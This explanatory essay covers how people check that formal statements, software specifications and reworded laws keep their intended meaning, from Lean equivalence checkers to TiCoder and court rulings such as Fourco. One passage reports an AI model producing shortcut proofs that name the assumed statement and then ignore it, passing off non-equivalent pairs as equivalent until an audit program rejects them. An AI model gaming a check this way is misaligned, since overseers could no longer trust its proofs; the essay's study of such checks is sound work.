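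Bridges weaken this guarantee. Many library equations hold only under certain conditions, and SemantEq's definition allows the library to prove those conditions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a conditional equation of this kind can connect any two statements that the library proves equivalent. So the definition alone does not fully avoid the puzzle about 5 and √2, and the programs that apply it need further checks.

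### Why SemantEq inspects the finished proof

People and AI models usually write Lean proofs as short lists of commands, such as "simplify" or "search the library". Lean turns these into a complete proof, called a proof term, that spells out every fact used. A statement's name can appear in the commands without appearing in the proof term, so SemantEq's programs inspect the proof term.

One of them, SemantEq-Eval, searches for chains without using an AI model. Before it tries to derive one statement from another, it tests whether it can prove any newly added part without assuming the other statement. If it can, it rejects the pair, as it would if a candidate added "and 2+2=4" to "√2 is irrational". After finding a proof, the program checks which facts the proof uses and repeats each successful step without the assumption. If a step still works, the program discards the proof because the step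 didn't need the assumption.

Li and colleagues compared this program with BEq+ on 1,303 pairs from ProofNetVerif, a collection of formal statements that people labelled as faithful or not. Precision is the share of accepted pairs that are equivalent, and recall is the share of equivalent pairs that the judge accepts.

| Judge | Equivalent pairs accepted, of 369 | Non-equivalent pairs accepted, of 934 | Precision | Recall |
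|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemantEq-Eval | 242 | 0 | 100% | 65.6% |
| BEq+ | 228 | 10 | 95.8% | 61.8% |

SemantEq-Eval wrongly rejected about a third of the equivalent pairs. In a related test, giving it 8.9 times as much computing time led it to accept at most three more pairs, because many of the missing proofs needed a step the search cannot perform, such as constructing a new mathematical object. A rejection is therefore weak evidence of drift in meaning, much like a failed proof in regression verification.

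An AI model can find more of these proofs, but it also finds more shortcuts. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol to prove that each statement implies the other for 407 equivalent pairs and 104 non-equivalent ones. When told to find the shortest valid proof or any valid proof, in two of the four prompts, it proved both directions for 43 and 45 of the non-equivalent pairs, or about two in five. In one case it named the assumed statement, never referred to it again, and finished with a library theorem.

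A second program, SemantEq-ProofAudit, then checked the model's proofs. It accepted none of the 104 non-equivalent pairs under any prompt. When the prompt told the model to derive every part of the conclusion from the assumed statement, the program accepted 330 of the 407 equivalent pairs (81%), compared with 266 for the search without a model. Because the model wrote the proofs and a separate program approved them, a stronger prover could help without loosening the standard.

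The zero out of 104 is weaker evidence than it looks, because rejections by Li and colleagues' own programs helped determine which pairs are in the group. ProofNetVerif originally labelled 102 of these pairs faithful, and Li and colleagues relabelled them after a review. They chose 88 of them for review because their programs had failed to accept them, though people made the final decisions.

The comparison with BEq+ is more robust. Under the original labels, SemantEq-Eval still accepted no non-equivalent pairs, although its recall fell to 51.4%, compared with 48.8% for BEq+. Li and colleagues know of one false acceptance in a part of the collection they did not score.

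How to judge some of the relabelled pairs depends on how strict an overseer wants to be. In a 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad problem, the task is to find all functions from positive numbers to positive numbers that meet two conditions. The only answer is f(x) = 1/x. The reference assumes that the functions' values are positive, while the candidate lists this as a third condition. The candidate therefore includes an extra claim, that every solution has positive values, which is true but isn't part of the reference.

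A hand-written proof showed that the two versions were logically equivalent, and a strong AI model judged that they had the same meaning. But Li and colleagues relabelled the pair as non-equivalent because the audit kept rejecting proofs of the equivalence. When they moved the positivity requirement into an opening assumption, the audit accepted the proofs in both directions. A mathematician who had approved the problem might be happy with either version.

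SemantEq also inherits any mistake in the reference. A candidate that copies the mistake will pass, and one that corrects it may fail.

### Testing a statement by its consequences

Often nobody has a trusted formal reference. In *The Faithfulness Gap*, a June 2026 workshop paper, Mohammad and Sheikh address this case by comparing what follows from a formal statement with what should follow from the original sentence.

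Their method looks for four classes of drift, including swapping "for every" and "there is", dropping a condition, and treating a mathematical object as the wrong type. For each class, a program makes an altered copy of the sentence. An AI model then writes probes, which are statements that should follow from the original but not from the altered copy, or the reverse. The method translates the probes into Lean and spends up to 30 seconds on each, looking for a proof that the candidate implies the probe or that the probe implies the candidate. The pattern of results is the candidate's "fingerprint".

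For example, a function that is continuous on a closed interval is uniformly continuous there, meaning that points close enough together always have nearly equal values, and the same "close enough" works across the whole interval. One candidate left out the word "closed". A probe exposed the omission with the function 1/x between 0 and 1. This function is continuous, so the altered theorem implies that it is uniformly continuous, but near 0 even very close points can have values that are far apart.

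Mohammad and Sheikh tested the method on DriftBench, their own collection of sentences paired with Lean statements. They report 2,183 pairs, although their breakdown adds up to 2,132. The method detected 89.6% of the drifted pairs, with false alarms on 3.0% of the faithful ones. An AI judge detected 63.3% at the same false-alarm rate, and a simpler test, which checked only whether Lean could prove the candidate, detected 41.2%.

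DriftBench favours this method because fixed rules created the benchmark's drifted statements, and the method's probes target the same kinds of change. A separate test on 384 formalizations written by an AI model is more informative. Mohammad and Sheikh measured agreement with human experts on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their method scored 0.77 and AI judges scored 0.58, while agreement between two experts was 0.81.

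The method was weakest on changes of type, detecting 66% of them. Mohammad and Sheikh estimate that a single probe detects such a change 31% of the time. If probes failed independently, eight of them would all miss a change only about 5% of the time (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05), but the full method used 32 probes and still missed 34% of these changes. This suggests that some changes are missed by nearly every probe.

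### Does the definition escape the puzzle?

Mohammad and Sheikh define faithfulness through provable equivalence. They imagine drawing a formal statement I at random from those that competent mathematicians would accept as translations of the original sentence. A candidate F is faithful, up to a tolerance ε, if

Pr[T ⊢ F ↔ I] ≥ 1 − ε.

Here T ⊢ F ↔ I means that F and I provably imply each other in the library's theory T. With ε = 0.05, the candidate must be provably equivalent to at least 95% of the acceptable translations, weighted by how likely each is to be drawn.

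This definition does not solve the puzzle. If the original sentence is a theorem, its correct translations are theorems too, and every other theorem is provably equivalent to them. For example, "5 is prime" would count as a perfectly faithful translation of "√2 is irrational".

Fingerprints have the same problem, because with an ideal prover, all theorems would have the same fingerprint. Suppose F is a theorem. Anything that follows from F is also a theorem, and every theorem follows from F, so F's consequences are exactly the theorems. Every probe, even a false one, implies F, because F can be proved without it.

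One of the paper's examples is the statement that a continuous function on a compact set (such as a closed interval) attains its maximum. A correct translation says that if the set is not empty, it contains a point x where the function is at least as high as at every point y. The drifted version says that for every y there is some x where the function is at least as high as at y, which is trivial because x can be y itself. Both statements are theorems, so the definition counts them as equivalent. The method can tell them apart only if Lean fails to find some of the proofs within 30 seconds.

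Mohammad and Sheikh found that 63% of the false alarms on the AI-written statements came from incomplete proof searches, and they suggest using stronger provers. But when the statements are all true, a stronger prover would also make drift harder to detect. The method is more reliable when drift makes a statement false. For example, if the translation of the maximum theorem doesn't exclude the empty set, it is false, because an empty set has no highest point.

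The method can also miss false statements. Another example starts from the claim that every group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective. A group is a collection with an operation, such as addition, that can always be undone. The candidate replaced groups with monoids, whose operation may not be possible to undo, and this made the claim false. The method still rated the candidate faithful, and Mohammad and Sheikh describe the change as a difference of convention.

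But the new statement is false. A counterexample is the map that sends each pair of natural numbers (a, b) to a + b. Only (0, 0) goes to 0, so the kernel is trivial, but (1, 0) and (0, 1) both go to 1, so the map is not injective. The new statement is not equivalent to the original even by the paper's own definition.

### What a Lean check leaves to human readers

When Lean has checked a proof, someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. In the formal version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are natural numbers and n is at least 3. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Requiring a proof catches this kind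 of mistake, since nobody can prove a false statement, but it doesn't catch a mistake that turns a hard theorem into an easy one.

An expert would spot the problem with Fermat's theorem in two lines of code. Other statements depend on definitions that few people have read. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Xena reports having met nobody who claims to have carefully checked the library's definitions of the 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups.

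Xena considers the existence of the proof to be by far the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is right. This is partly convincing, because a wrong definition of one of the listed groups would probably make the classification false and therefore impossible to prove. The proof is weaker evidence against an error that makes the theorem easier to prove, such as a definition of "simple group" that leaves some groups out.

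Sometimes the formal theorem is openly different from the paper's main theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena counts 290 theorems with code and finds that in about 38 cases (13%) the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper, so the code does not confirm the claimed proof. OpenAI had said only that the code accompanied the papers, but a reader who heard that the paper came with a Lean proof could easily assume that Lean had checked the conjecture.

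## How do engineers check a formal specification against the request behind it?

A program verifier checks code against its specification, not against the request behind it, so if the specification is wrong, the proof can be valid and the code useless. A specification usually has a precondition, which describes the inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition, which describes an acceptable result. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, a post on the blog Proofs and Intuitions, Sergey (2026) notes that every program passes if no input satisfies the precondition or if every result satisfies the postcondition. Real mistakes are harder to spot than these, and few clients can read the formulas.

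### What the program cannot observe

A request and its specification often describe different things. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, defines a requirement as a condition on the environment, meaning the world outside the machine. A specification is a restricted kind of requirement that a programmer can build from without knowing anything more about that world. In "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering", also from 1997, Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson explained how domain knowledge connects the two. Domain knowledge consists of facts about the environment that hold whatever the program does. The specification is good enough if

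D, S ⊢ R,

which means that the domain assumptions D and the specification S together imply the requirement R. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, a set of lecture slides, call this the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula.

Part of the record-deletion rule shows how it works:

- **R:** The program deletes no customer record until the manager has agreed.
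- **S:** The program deletes a record only after it receives a "confirm" click for that record from the manager's account.
- **D:** Only the manager uses that account, and the manager clicks "confirm" only after agreeing.

The program can detect a click but not an agreement, so S covers only the click. S and D together guarantee R, but S alone does not. If the manager gives an assistant the password, D is false and the program may delete records the manager has never heard of. A verifier would still correctly report that the code meets S.

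An overseer who approved the requirement R therefore has to approve D as well. D can also become false later, for example if the firm introduces shared accounts, and then R fails even though the specification S hasn't changed. If D and S contradict each other, they imply every requirement, so someone must also check that both can be true at once.

The terms in a formal specification also need to be linked to what they describe in the world. Zave and Jackson called this link a designation, which *Terminology*, a course page based on their paper, defines as an informal description of what a basic formal term means. Suppose the client takes the variable "confirmed" to mean that the manager has clicked the button, and the programmer takes it to mean that the manager has received a notice. Both would write the same formula, so a solver could not detect the difference. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements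 Engineering* (2025), a survey of research, likewise concludes that checking requirements depends heavily on domain knowledge.

### Inspection and traceability

Engineers usually check a specification by inspection, with several people comparing it to the request and recording any defects. Inspectors can use what they know about the client's business, so they may notice a false assumption that appears in neither text. But they have to understand the formulas, which Sergey says takes considerable training, and even experts miss things. When Lahiri and colleagues ran automated tests on specifications that people had already labelled for quality, they found three wrong labels and two specifications with copying errors.

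Traceability is a more mechanical check, in which engineers link each requirement to the clauses that implement it and each clause to the requirement that justifies it. If someone drops the legal hold from the deletion rule, the hold requirement will have no linked clause, and if someone adds a restriction that nobody asked for, the new clause will have no linked requirement. But the links still look complete when a clause specifies five years and its requirement specifies seven. Traceability also can't reveal a requirement that nobody wrote down when splitting up the request.

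*Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks an AI model to split a request into small requirements and write test cases for each. For "find the most frequent element", one requirement is a tie-breaking rule that makes 1 the answer for the list 1, 2. A specification that also accepts 2 fails a test linked to that requirement, and the model rewrites only the clause concerned. With Claude Opus 4.5, the system scored 86.6% on a benchmark for writing specifications.

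The expected answers for these tests come from a reference program, which an AI model may have written. If the model misreads the request both when splitting it up and when writing the reference program, the expected answers will match the misreading.

### Testing a specification on single cases

Engineers can also test whether a specification forces the right answer in a simple case. Nik Swamy and Shuvendu Lahiri call their version small proof-oriented tests. To test a sorting specification, an engineer might have the verifier prove, using the specification and not the code, that the input 3, 1, 2 must give 1, 2, 3. If the specification requires only that the output be in order and contain every item of the input, the proof fails, because 1, 2, 3, 10 would also be acceptable.

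*Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests* (2026) reports that a first round of these tests found gaps in the specifications of eight textbook algorithms. For example, the specification for adding an item to a hash table, a common way of storing data, did not guarantee that the addition would succeed.

These proofs are often slow in Lean, so Sergey looks for counterexamples instead. Given an input and its intended output, the method checks that the precondition allows the input and that the postcondition accepts the output. It then generates random alternative outputs and checks whether the postcondition wrongly accepts any of them. In the sorting example, an empty list should give an empty list, but the generator soon tries a list containing only 0, which the faulty specification wrongly accepts.

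This method found that about 10% of the specifications in leading benchmarks for verified programming were too weak. Sergey said when announcing the post that people had written these weak specifications, so the problem isn't limited to AI-written ones. But the search for alternatives assumes that each input has only one correct output. A request for any shortest route between two towns may have several correct answers, and a specification that accepts them all would fail the check even though it is correct.

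### From formula to words and back

Unlike these tests, a round-trip check doesn't need anyone to supply the right answers. An AI model translates the request into a formula, translates the formula back into words (a back-translation), and then translates those words into a second formula. A solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent.

Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, tried this on 64 safety requirements for a hemodialysis machine, which filters the blood of patients with kidney failure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated the requirements, and all 64 passed. Of 144 requirements for a pump that delivers pain medication, 135 passed at first and the other nine passed after one round of repair. The mismatches included missing "else" branches, which say what to do when a condition does not hold.

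Hall and Eiers also tested whether the solver could detect deliberate changes. They made 256 altered versions of the dialysis requirements, based on types of fault in reports to the US Food and Drug Administration. Some suppressed an alarm and others changed a limit. The solver detected 249 of them (97.3%) when it compared them with the original formulas. In a separate test, they altered each of the 64 requirements by hand, in English, and the system detected 63 of the changes. None of the 64 changes made the requirements contradict each other, so a check for contradictions alone would have missed them all.

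But these results don't show that the original formulas were right. The mutation tests treat the formulas as the standard, and the round trip never compares them with the request. The steps are:

request → first formula → back-translation → second formula

The solver compares only the two formulas. Suppose the request specifies "seven years" but the first formula contains "five years". An accurate back-translation keeps "five years", as does the second formula made from it, so the solver reports that the formulas are equivalent. The round trip can catch an error in the later steps, or an unstable reading that changes from one translation to the next, but not an error in the first step that the later steps repeat.

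The formal language can cause such an error. Hall and Eiers acknowledge that their language describes only the machine's current state, so it can only approximate a requirement that the blood pump "stops and remains stopped". If the first formula omits "remains stopped", the back-translation will omit it too, and the second formula will match the first.

A solver can also treat a desired condition as a fact. One dialysis requirement is that the conductivity of the dialysis fluid must stay within a certain range, and another specifies what the machine must do when it leaves that range. The audit flagged the second as redundant because it never applies if the first always holds. But in Zave and Jackson's terms, the first is something the client wants, not an assumption about the world, and the second covers the cases where the first fails. Hall and Eiers treat such a flag as a reason for an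 engineer to review the requirement, not as permission to delete it.

The back-translation is more useful when someone compares it with the request. Amster and colleagues' *claimcheck* makes this comparison using a back-translation written by a model that has not seen the request.

### Voting, and what happens when errors are shared

Hall and Eiers also asked the model to formalize each dialysis requirement five separate times. For 12 of the 64, the formulas were not all equivalent, even though every requirement had passed the round trip. Many of the disagreements were about boundaries. For example, one requirement covered flow rates of "0 to 200 mL/min" and another covered "200 to 400 mL/min", so it was unclear which applied at exactly 200. The model then reworded the 12 requirements until all its formulas agreed. That removed the ambiguity, but an engineer still had to check that the model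 had chosen the intended reading.

The other 52 are harder to interpret. If the model produces a second reading one time in five, five independent samples will all miss it about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If the model never produces the intended reading, taking more samples won't reveal it.

Many systems also choose an answer by grouping the samples that mean the same and accepting the largest group. This works if right answers tend to agree and wrong ones differ from each other, but a model often repeats the same mistake.

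Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, use the term "detrimental semantic collapse" for cases in which every sampled program behaves the same way and all are wrong. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, all now superseded, to write each program ten times. One task asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text. Claude repeatedly wrote programs that returned the largest number of any kind, but the task's tests required the largest whole number. A user who saw ten matching programs would have no reason to suspect a problem.

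On the original tasks, the models collapsed onto a wrong answer for over 3% of HumanEval, 10% to 16% of MBPP and 18% to 32% of LiveCodeBench, a collection of harder competition problems. Some of the LiveCodeBench errors probably came from difficulty rather than misreading. When the MBPP descriptions were made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, the rate rose to between 23% and 55%. No programmer could reliably guess the intended behaviour from such descriptions, but a careful one might ask for clarification. Because the models' answers matched, they gave no sign that clarification was needed.

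This matters for tools that question the user only when the samples disagree. Richter and Papadakis simulated one with GPT-4.1-mini, with another model that knew the intended behaviour playing the user. The tool returned a wrong program without asking anything on 11% to 50% of tasks, depending on the set of tasks. When it did ask, the questions sometimes led to agreement on a wrong program, because they covered only the differences between programs the model had already written. If two programs shared a basic mistake and differed on an edge case, the tool asked about the edge case.

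Taking more samples helps somewhat but is expensive. To be 95% confident that under 1% of a model's programs follow a different interpretation of the task, a user needs about 300 samples that all behave alike, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Richter and Papadakis put the cost for the 378 MBPP tasks at over $391 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with $1.30 for one sample per task.

### Formalizing the request in two languages

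Dai and colleagues try to make shared errors less likely by having the model write the specification in two languages with different structures. Their main example is can_arrange, the task from the first section, in which the program must return the last position where the numbers in a list drop, or −1 if they never do.

Qwen3.6-Flash formalized the request 30 times. Eight of its specifications wrongly allowed −1 even when the list contained such a drop, and only five were correct. Voting therefore selected the mistaken version, and more samples would probably have widened its lead.

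As a result, the verifier can't detect some bugs. Dai and colleagues describe a program that searches the list backwards but stops before checking position 1. For the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, it returns −1 instead of 1. The specification that won the vote accepts this result, which the correct specification rejects.

The method cuts ten of the model's specifications, whether right or wrong, into fragments, and each fragment becomes a construct, or building block, in a new language. The two languages cut the same specifications in different places. For example, one might have one construct for "if the list has a drop, then …" and another for the rest of the sentence, while the other might have separate constructs for "if … then …", the condition and the result. The same statement then has two parts in one language and three in the other, so the model can't reuse the structure of its first answer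 and only swap the words.

The model writes ten specifications in each language, and the method accepts one only if a solver proves it equivalent to one in the other language. For can_arrange, the correct version appeared in both languages, and the method accepted it. The difference in structure between the languages seems to matter, because when Dai and colleagues instead built each language from a random half of the starting specifications, one language produced no correct version and the method accepted the mistake they shared.

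They compared the methods on HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval, and on LiveCodeBench. The table averages their results for three model settings. A specification counts as correct if it accepts every right output tested and rejects at least one wrong output from each faulty program.

| Method | Accepted specifications that were correct, HumanEval+ | Same, LiveCodeBench | Tasks with any accepted specification, HumanEval+ | Same, LiveCodeBench |
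|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 52% | 43% | 73% | 49% |
| Round trip | 49% | 28% | 65% | 52% |
| Two languages | 60% | 57% | 30% | 9% |

The two-language method was right more often, but it left most tasks without a specification, partly because the models' starting samples included a correct one for only 39% of the HumanEval+ tasks and 13% of the LiveCodeBench tasks. The round trip still accepted at least one specification for 52% of the LiveCodeBench tasks, so for at least three-quarters of those it must have accepted only wrong ones.

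Even with two languages, about four in ten accepted specifications failed the correctness test, although some of these failures were due to solver timeouts. On HumanEval+, when two specifications were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25% of the time if they were in the same language and 22% of the time if they were in different languages. On LiveCodeBench, the figures were 10% and 6%. Most of the false acceptances came from tasks with no correct specification among the starting samples, where the fragments may have carried the same misreading into both languages.

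Disagreement between the languages can reveal where a request is ambiguous. One task is to check whether a word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside another word, but the description doesn't specify the answer when the word to look for is empty. Eight of ten specifications in one language required "false" for this case, while all ten in the other required "true". Comparing them doesn't establish which answer the user wanted, but it does identify the empty word as a case to ask the user about.

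### Showing the user a case on which the readings differ

*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, a system built around such questions. TiCoder has a model generate several programs and several tests, then runs every test on every program. It shows the user the test that divides the programs most evenly between passing and failing, because either answer will then eliminate many of them. Each test's score is the size of the smaller group divided by the size of the larger, so a test that two programs pass and three fail scores 2/3, and a test that all five pass scores 0.

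One request was for a function that recognizes sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore. TiCoder might prompt the user to say whether "aa_bb_cc" should count. A user who wants exactly two sequences says no, and the system discards every program that accepts that string. The user doesn't need to read any code or notice beforehand that the request was ambiguous.

Fakhoury and colleagues tested the idea with 15 programmers. Each did three tasks, using a different assistant for each, and had to find the one correct program among the suggestions or report that there was none. The first assistant showed five programs. The second began by showing two tests and asking whether each was right, then removed the programs that conflicted with the answers. The third showed the same test inputs but asked the programmer to supply the outputs.

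| | Five programs, no questions | Judge a proposed output | Supply the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental load (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The gain from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, but the gain to 64% and the differences in time were not. Both kinds of question significantly reduced the mental load participants reported. Lahiri describes the participants as professional developers, though nine of the 15 came from academia.

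The set-up favoured TiCoder in some ways. Fakhoury and colleagues chose tests they knew would eliminate one or two of the five programs, so participants who answered correctly had fewer left to examine. The participants also worked from clear task descriptions and could ask the interviewer about them. The study therefore shows that concrete cases help people recognize a program that fits a known intent, but it is weaker evidence that they help people who haven't yet decided what they want.

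Users can also answer wrongly. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed answer accepted it, but half of those who had to supply an answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have accepted 3 if the system had proposed it. A wrong answer eliminates every correct program, so they recommend letting users skip a question.

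Concrete cases seem to help AI models as well. Hall and Eiers gave Claude 65 questions about what the dialysis machine must do in particular situations, and let it revise answers that the solver rejected. With no feedback, 55% of its final answers were correct. This rose to 80% when the feedback listed the violated requirements, and to 98.5% when it also included a machine state in which the answer failed.

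Lahiri argues that questions like TiCoder's are the best place to start, because only the user knows the intent and has limited time to explain it. Most requests are incomplete, so the text doesn't contain the full meaning for a model to translate. A few approved tests can settle the most likely misunderstandings and can be reused to check later versions of the code. For software that needs stronger guarantees, the user can then approve general rules, followed by a full specification that a verifier can check on every input.

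Because TiCoder looks for tests on which programs disagree, it can miss a misreading they all share, as voting can. If every program returns the largest number of any kind, a test with the list 3, 7.5 doesn't divide them and scores 0, but a user who saw the proposed answer 7.5 could still reject it. Showing users some of the tests on which all the programs agree, which TiCoder now ranks last, would catch such misreadings, but users would have to answer more questions. Lahiri considers how to choose the questions an open problem, particularly for large programs, where producing enough different versions to compare takes a lot of resources.

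## How does the law treat a rewording that was meant to change nothing?

Unlike a software client, a legislature usually can't answer questions about what its words meant. By the time a dispute over a rewritten statute reaches court, the members who passed the original may have left or died, and they may never have agreed on what it meant. Judges then have to decide how much weight to give the old words, the new words and the legislature's assurance that both mean the same.

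Legal texts have long been reworded without any intent to change their meaning. The convention that drafted the US Constitution in 1787 sent its text to a Committee of Style, and Congress still has an office, the Office of the Law Revision Counsel, that routinely reorganizes its laws into titles of the United States Code. The office's *Positive Law Codification* describes the result as a restatement that conforms to the "policy, intent, and purpose" of the original laws, while clarifying ambiguous provisions and resolving inconsistent ones. These aims can conflict, because clarifying a statute that has two fair readings usually requires the drafter to choose one.

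### The presumption of no change

American courts presume that when Congress reorganizes or rewords its laws, the new words don't change the law unless Congress clearly expressed an intention to change it. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this presumption in *Fourco Glass Co. v. Transmirra Products Corp.* (1957).

Fourco, a West Virginia corporation, had a regular place of business in New York. Transmirra sued it there for patent infringement, but the trial court found no showing that Fourco had infringed the patent in that district. Before 1948, a patent holder could sue in the district "of which the defendant is an inhabitant", or in any district where the defendant had infringed the patent and had a regular place of business. A corporation was an "inhabitant" only of the state where it was incorporated.

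In 1948 Congress revised the whole code that governs the federal courts. The patent section now allowed a suit "where the defendant resides". A separate section, about corporations in general, provided that any district where a corporation was doing business counted as its residence for choosing a court. Transmirra argued that this section defined "resides" in the patent section. Fourco argued that "resides" meant what "inhabitant" had meant.

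| Where the patent holder sues a corporation | Before 1948, and on Fourco's reading | On Transmirra's reading |
|---|---|---|
| The state where it is incorporated | Allowed | Allowed |
| A district where it has infringed and has a regular place of business | Allowed | Allowed |
| A district where it has a regular place of business but has not infringed | Not allowed | Allowed |
| A district where it only holds a licence to do business | Not allowed | Allowed |

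Under Transmirra's reading, the 1948 code was a weaker restatement that exposed corporations to patent suits in many more places. That reading also made the second row almost redundant, since a corporation with a regular place of business in a district is already doing business there.

The Court ruled for Fourco. The revisers who prepared the code explained in their notes that they made this change because "inhabitant" and "resident" were synonyms, and they mentioned no change in where patent holders could sue corporations. The chief reviser, William Barron, had also written that new phrasing in the code was only an effort to state the original meaning more simply. The Court added that a specific rule about patent suits prevails over a general rule about corporations.

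A lawyer who read only the 1948 code could reasonably have sided with Transmirra, as two federal appeals courts had, though three others had taken Fourco's view. Justice Harlan dissented because he thought the Court had given the revisers' notes too much weight and that the notes were unclear. The presumption protected people who had relied on the old law, but it also meant that nobody could safely interpret the new law without checking the old one.

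Courts followed *Fourco* for decades. Congress later amended the general section on corporations, and from 1990 the appeals court for patent cases held that the amendment had widened the choice of courts. In *TC Heartland v. Kraft Foods* (2017), the Supreme Court disagreed and held that, under the patent section, an American corporation still "resides" only in its state of incorporation, as it had decided in *Fourco*.

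The presumption does not hold when both the new words and the revisers' explanation indicate a change. The 1948 code also let judges transfer civil cases to a more convenient district. In *Ex parte Collett* (1949), a party argued that the law had not changed. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this because it found the new language clear. The revisers had also described the transfer power as new, and had illustrated the need for it with the case of a railway employee who lived and was injured in Ohio but sued in New York. *Fourco* was harder because each section was clear by itself and doubt arose only when the two were read together.

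### When neither text came first

The American presumption treats the older text as the standard. A treaty in several languages may have no older text, because the countries can adopt every version as an original on the same day. Under Article 33 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, these authentic texts have equal authority unless the treaty provides, or the parties agree, that one prevails. Interpreters presume that the terms have the same meaning in each text. If the texts still differ after the ordinary methods of interpretation, Article 33(4) requires interpreters to adopt the meaning that best reconciles them, considering the treaty's object and purpose.

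The International Court of Justice applied this rule in the *LaGrand* case (2001). Germany had sued the United States over the death sentence of Walter LaGrand, a German national, and the court had ordered the United States to do what it could to delay his execution while the case was pending. Arizona executed him anyway. The United States argued that such orders were not binding, because the English text of the court's founding statute refers to measures that "ought to be taken". The French text has "doivent être prises", or "must be taken".

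The judges held that the orders were binding. They reasoned that the power to make these orders exists to protect each side's rights until the court can rule, and that it would fail to do so if countries were free to ignore them. In effect, they chose the stronger of the two texts, but another treaty's purpose could favour the weaker one.

### Can a rule become clearer without changing?

Between 1998 and 2024, American judges and lawyers rewrote all five sets of federal court rules (appellate, criminal, civil, evidence and bankruptcy) in plainer English without intending to change their substance. *Redrafting All the Federal Court Rules* (2025), by Joseph Kimble, one of the project's style consultants, describes the process. The consultants had the final say on changes that affected only style. But if even a small minority of the committee thought a change affected substance, that view usually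 prevailed. A law professor checked each first draft for changes of substance, several committees reviewed it, and the public could comment. The archives hold more than 750 documents on points in the civil rules alone.

The committees left some wording alone because lawyers had attached so much meaning to it. They called such wording "sacred phrases", such as "transaction or occurrence", which helps decide which claims belong in the same case. They also kept ambiguities they couldn't resolve. For example, Civil Rule 59(a) allows a new trial for any reason for which courts have "heretofore" granted one. The committees kept "heretofore" because it could mean either before the rule's adoption in 1937 or up to the present day. A few useful amendments arguably changed the substance of the civil rules, and the Judicial Conference, the federal judges' policy-making body, handled these as separate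 proposals.

With each restyled rule, the committee included a note stating that the changes are only a matter of style. Like the revisers' notes in *Fourco*, this note gives a judge a reason to go back to the old wording when the new wording seems to mean something else. But in *Restyling the Civil Rules* (2004), Edward Cooper, a law professor and the civil rules committee's reporter, predicted that lawyers would eventually forget the notes and then find new meanings in the rules without knowing that older versions had existed.

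The project had determined critics, including Edward Hartnett in "Against (Mere) Restyling" (Notre Dame Law Review, 2006). Less than two months before the restyled civil rules took effect, Jeffrey Parker called for further review of them in *Newspeak in Court Rules* (2007). Cooper supported the project but set out the objections at length. Practising lawyers almost all told him that any real improvement in clarity would change the meaning.

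One of Kimble's own examples supports them. Civil Rule 34(a) lets one side in a lawsuit demand to inspect documents and objects. The old rule mentioned documents first, then "tangible things" that were in the other side's "possession, custody or control". As Kimble notes, the grammar seemed to apply this limit only to the things. Read literally, the rule let a party demand documents that the other side didn't have. The restyled rule puts the limit before both items. This makes it stricter than the old text, though surely faithful to what the drafters intended.

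The word "shall" caused wider trouble because judges had often treated it as leaving them some discretion. The consultants wanted to replace it with "must" wherever it meant "is required to". Under Rule 37, for example, a court "shall" make a party that disobeys an order to disclose evidence pay the resulting expenses, unless there is a good excuse. The drafters of a 1970 amendment wanted courts to do this more often, but many judges and lawyers believed that courts still rarely did. Changing "shall" to "must" might bring the rule closer to the drafters' intent while moving it further from established practice. A committee that promises to keep the present meaning has to decide which of the two that meaning is.

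Cooper also warned that redrafters can lose a meaning that the text never stated. Rule 19 allows a court, "in a proper case", to add someone to a lawsuit as an involuntary plaintiff. Courts generally understand this to cover far fewer cases than the words suggest. A redrafter who didn't know this could write a clear rule that covered too many cases. Even a faithful rewording can lead to disputes, because lawyers who know that nothing was supposed to change will still argue from any difference in wording that helps their clients.

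Cooper defends restyling but concedes that it will change some meanings. He argues that meanings would change anyway, because courts adapt rules to situations the drafters never considered, and that freezing every rule's present meaning would be a disaster. Clearer text, he says, would help the many people who consult a rule in a hurry, and courts could correct the occasional mistake by reading the new rules sensibly, as they had the old ones. He also thinks a rule can be reworded to match settled practice. For example, a 1970 amendment provided that a written question to the other side was "not necessarily objectionable" merely because it asked for an opinion. Courts had come to ignore "necessarily", so the project proposed to delete it.

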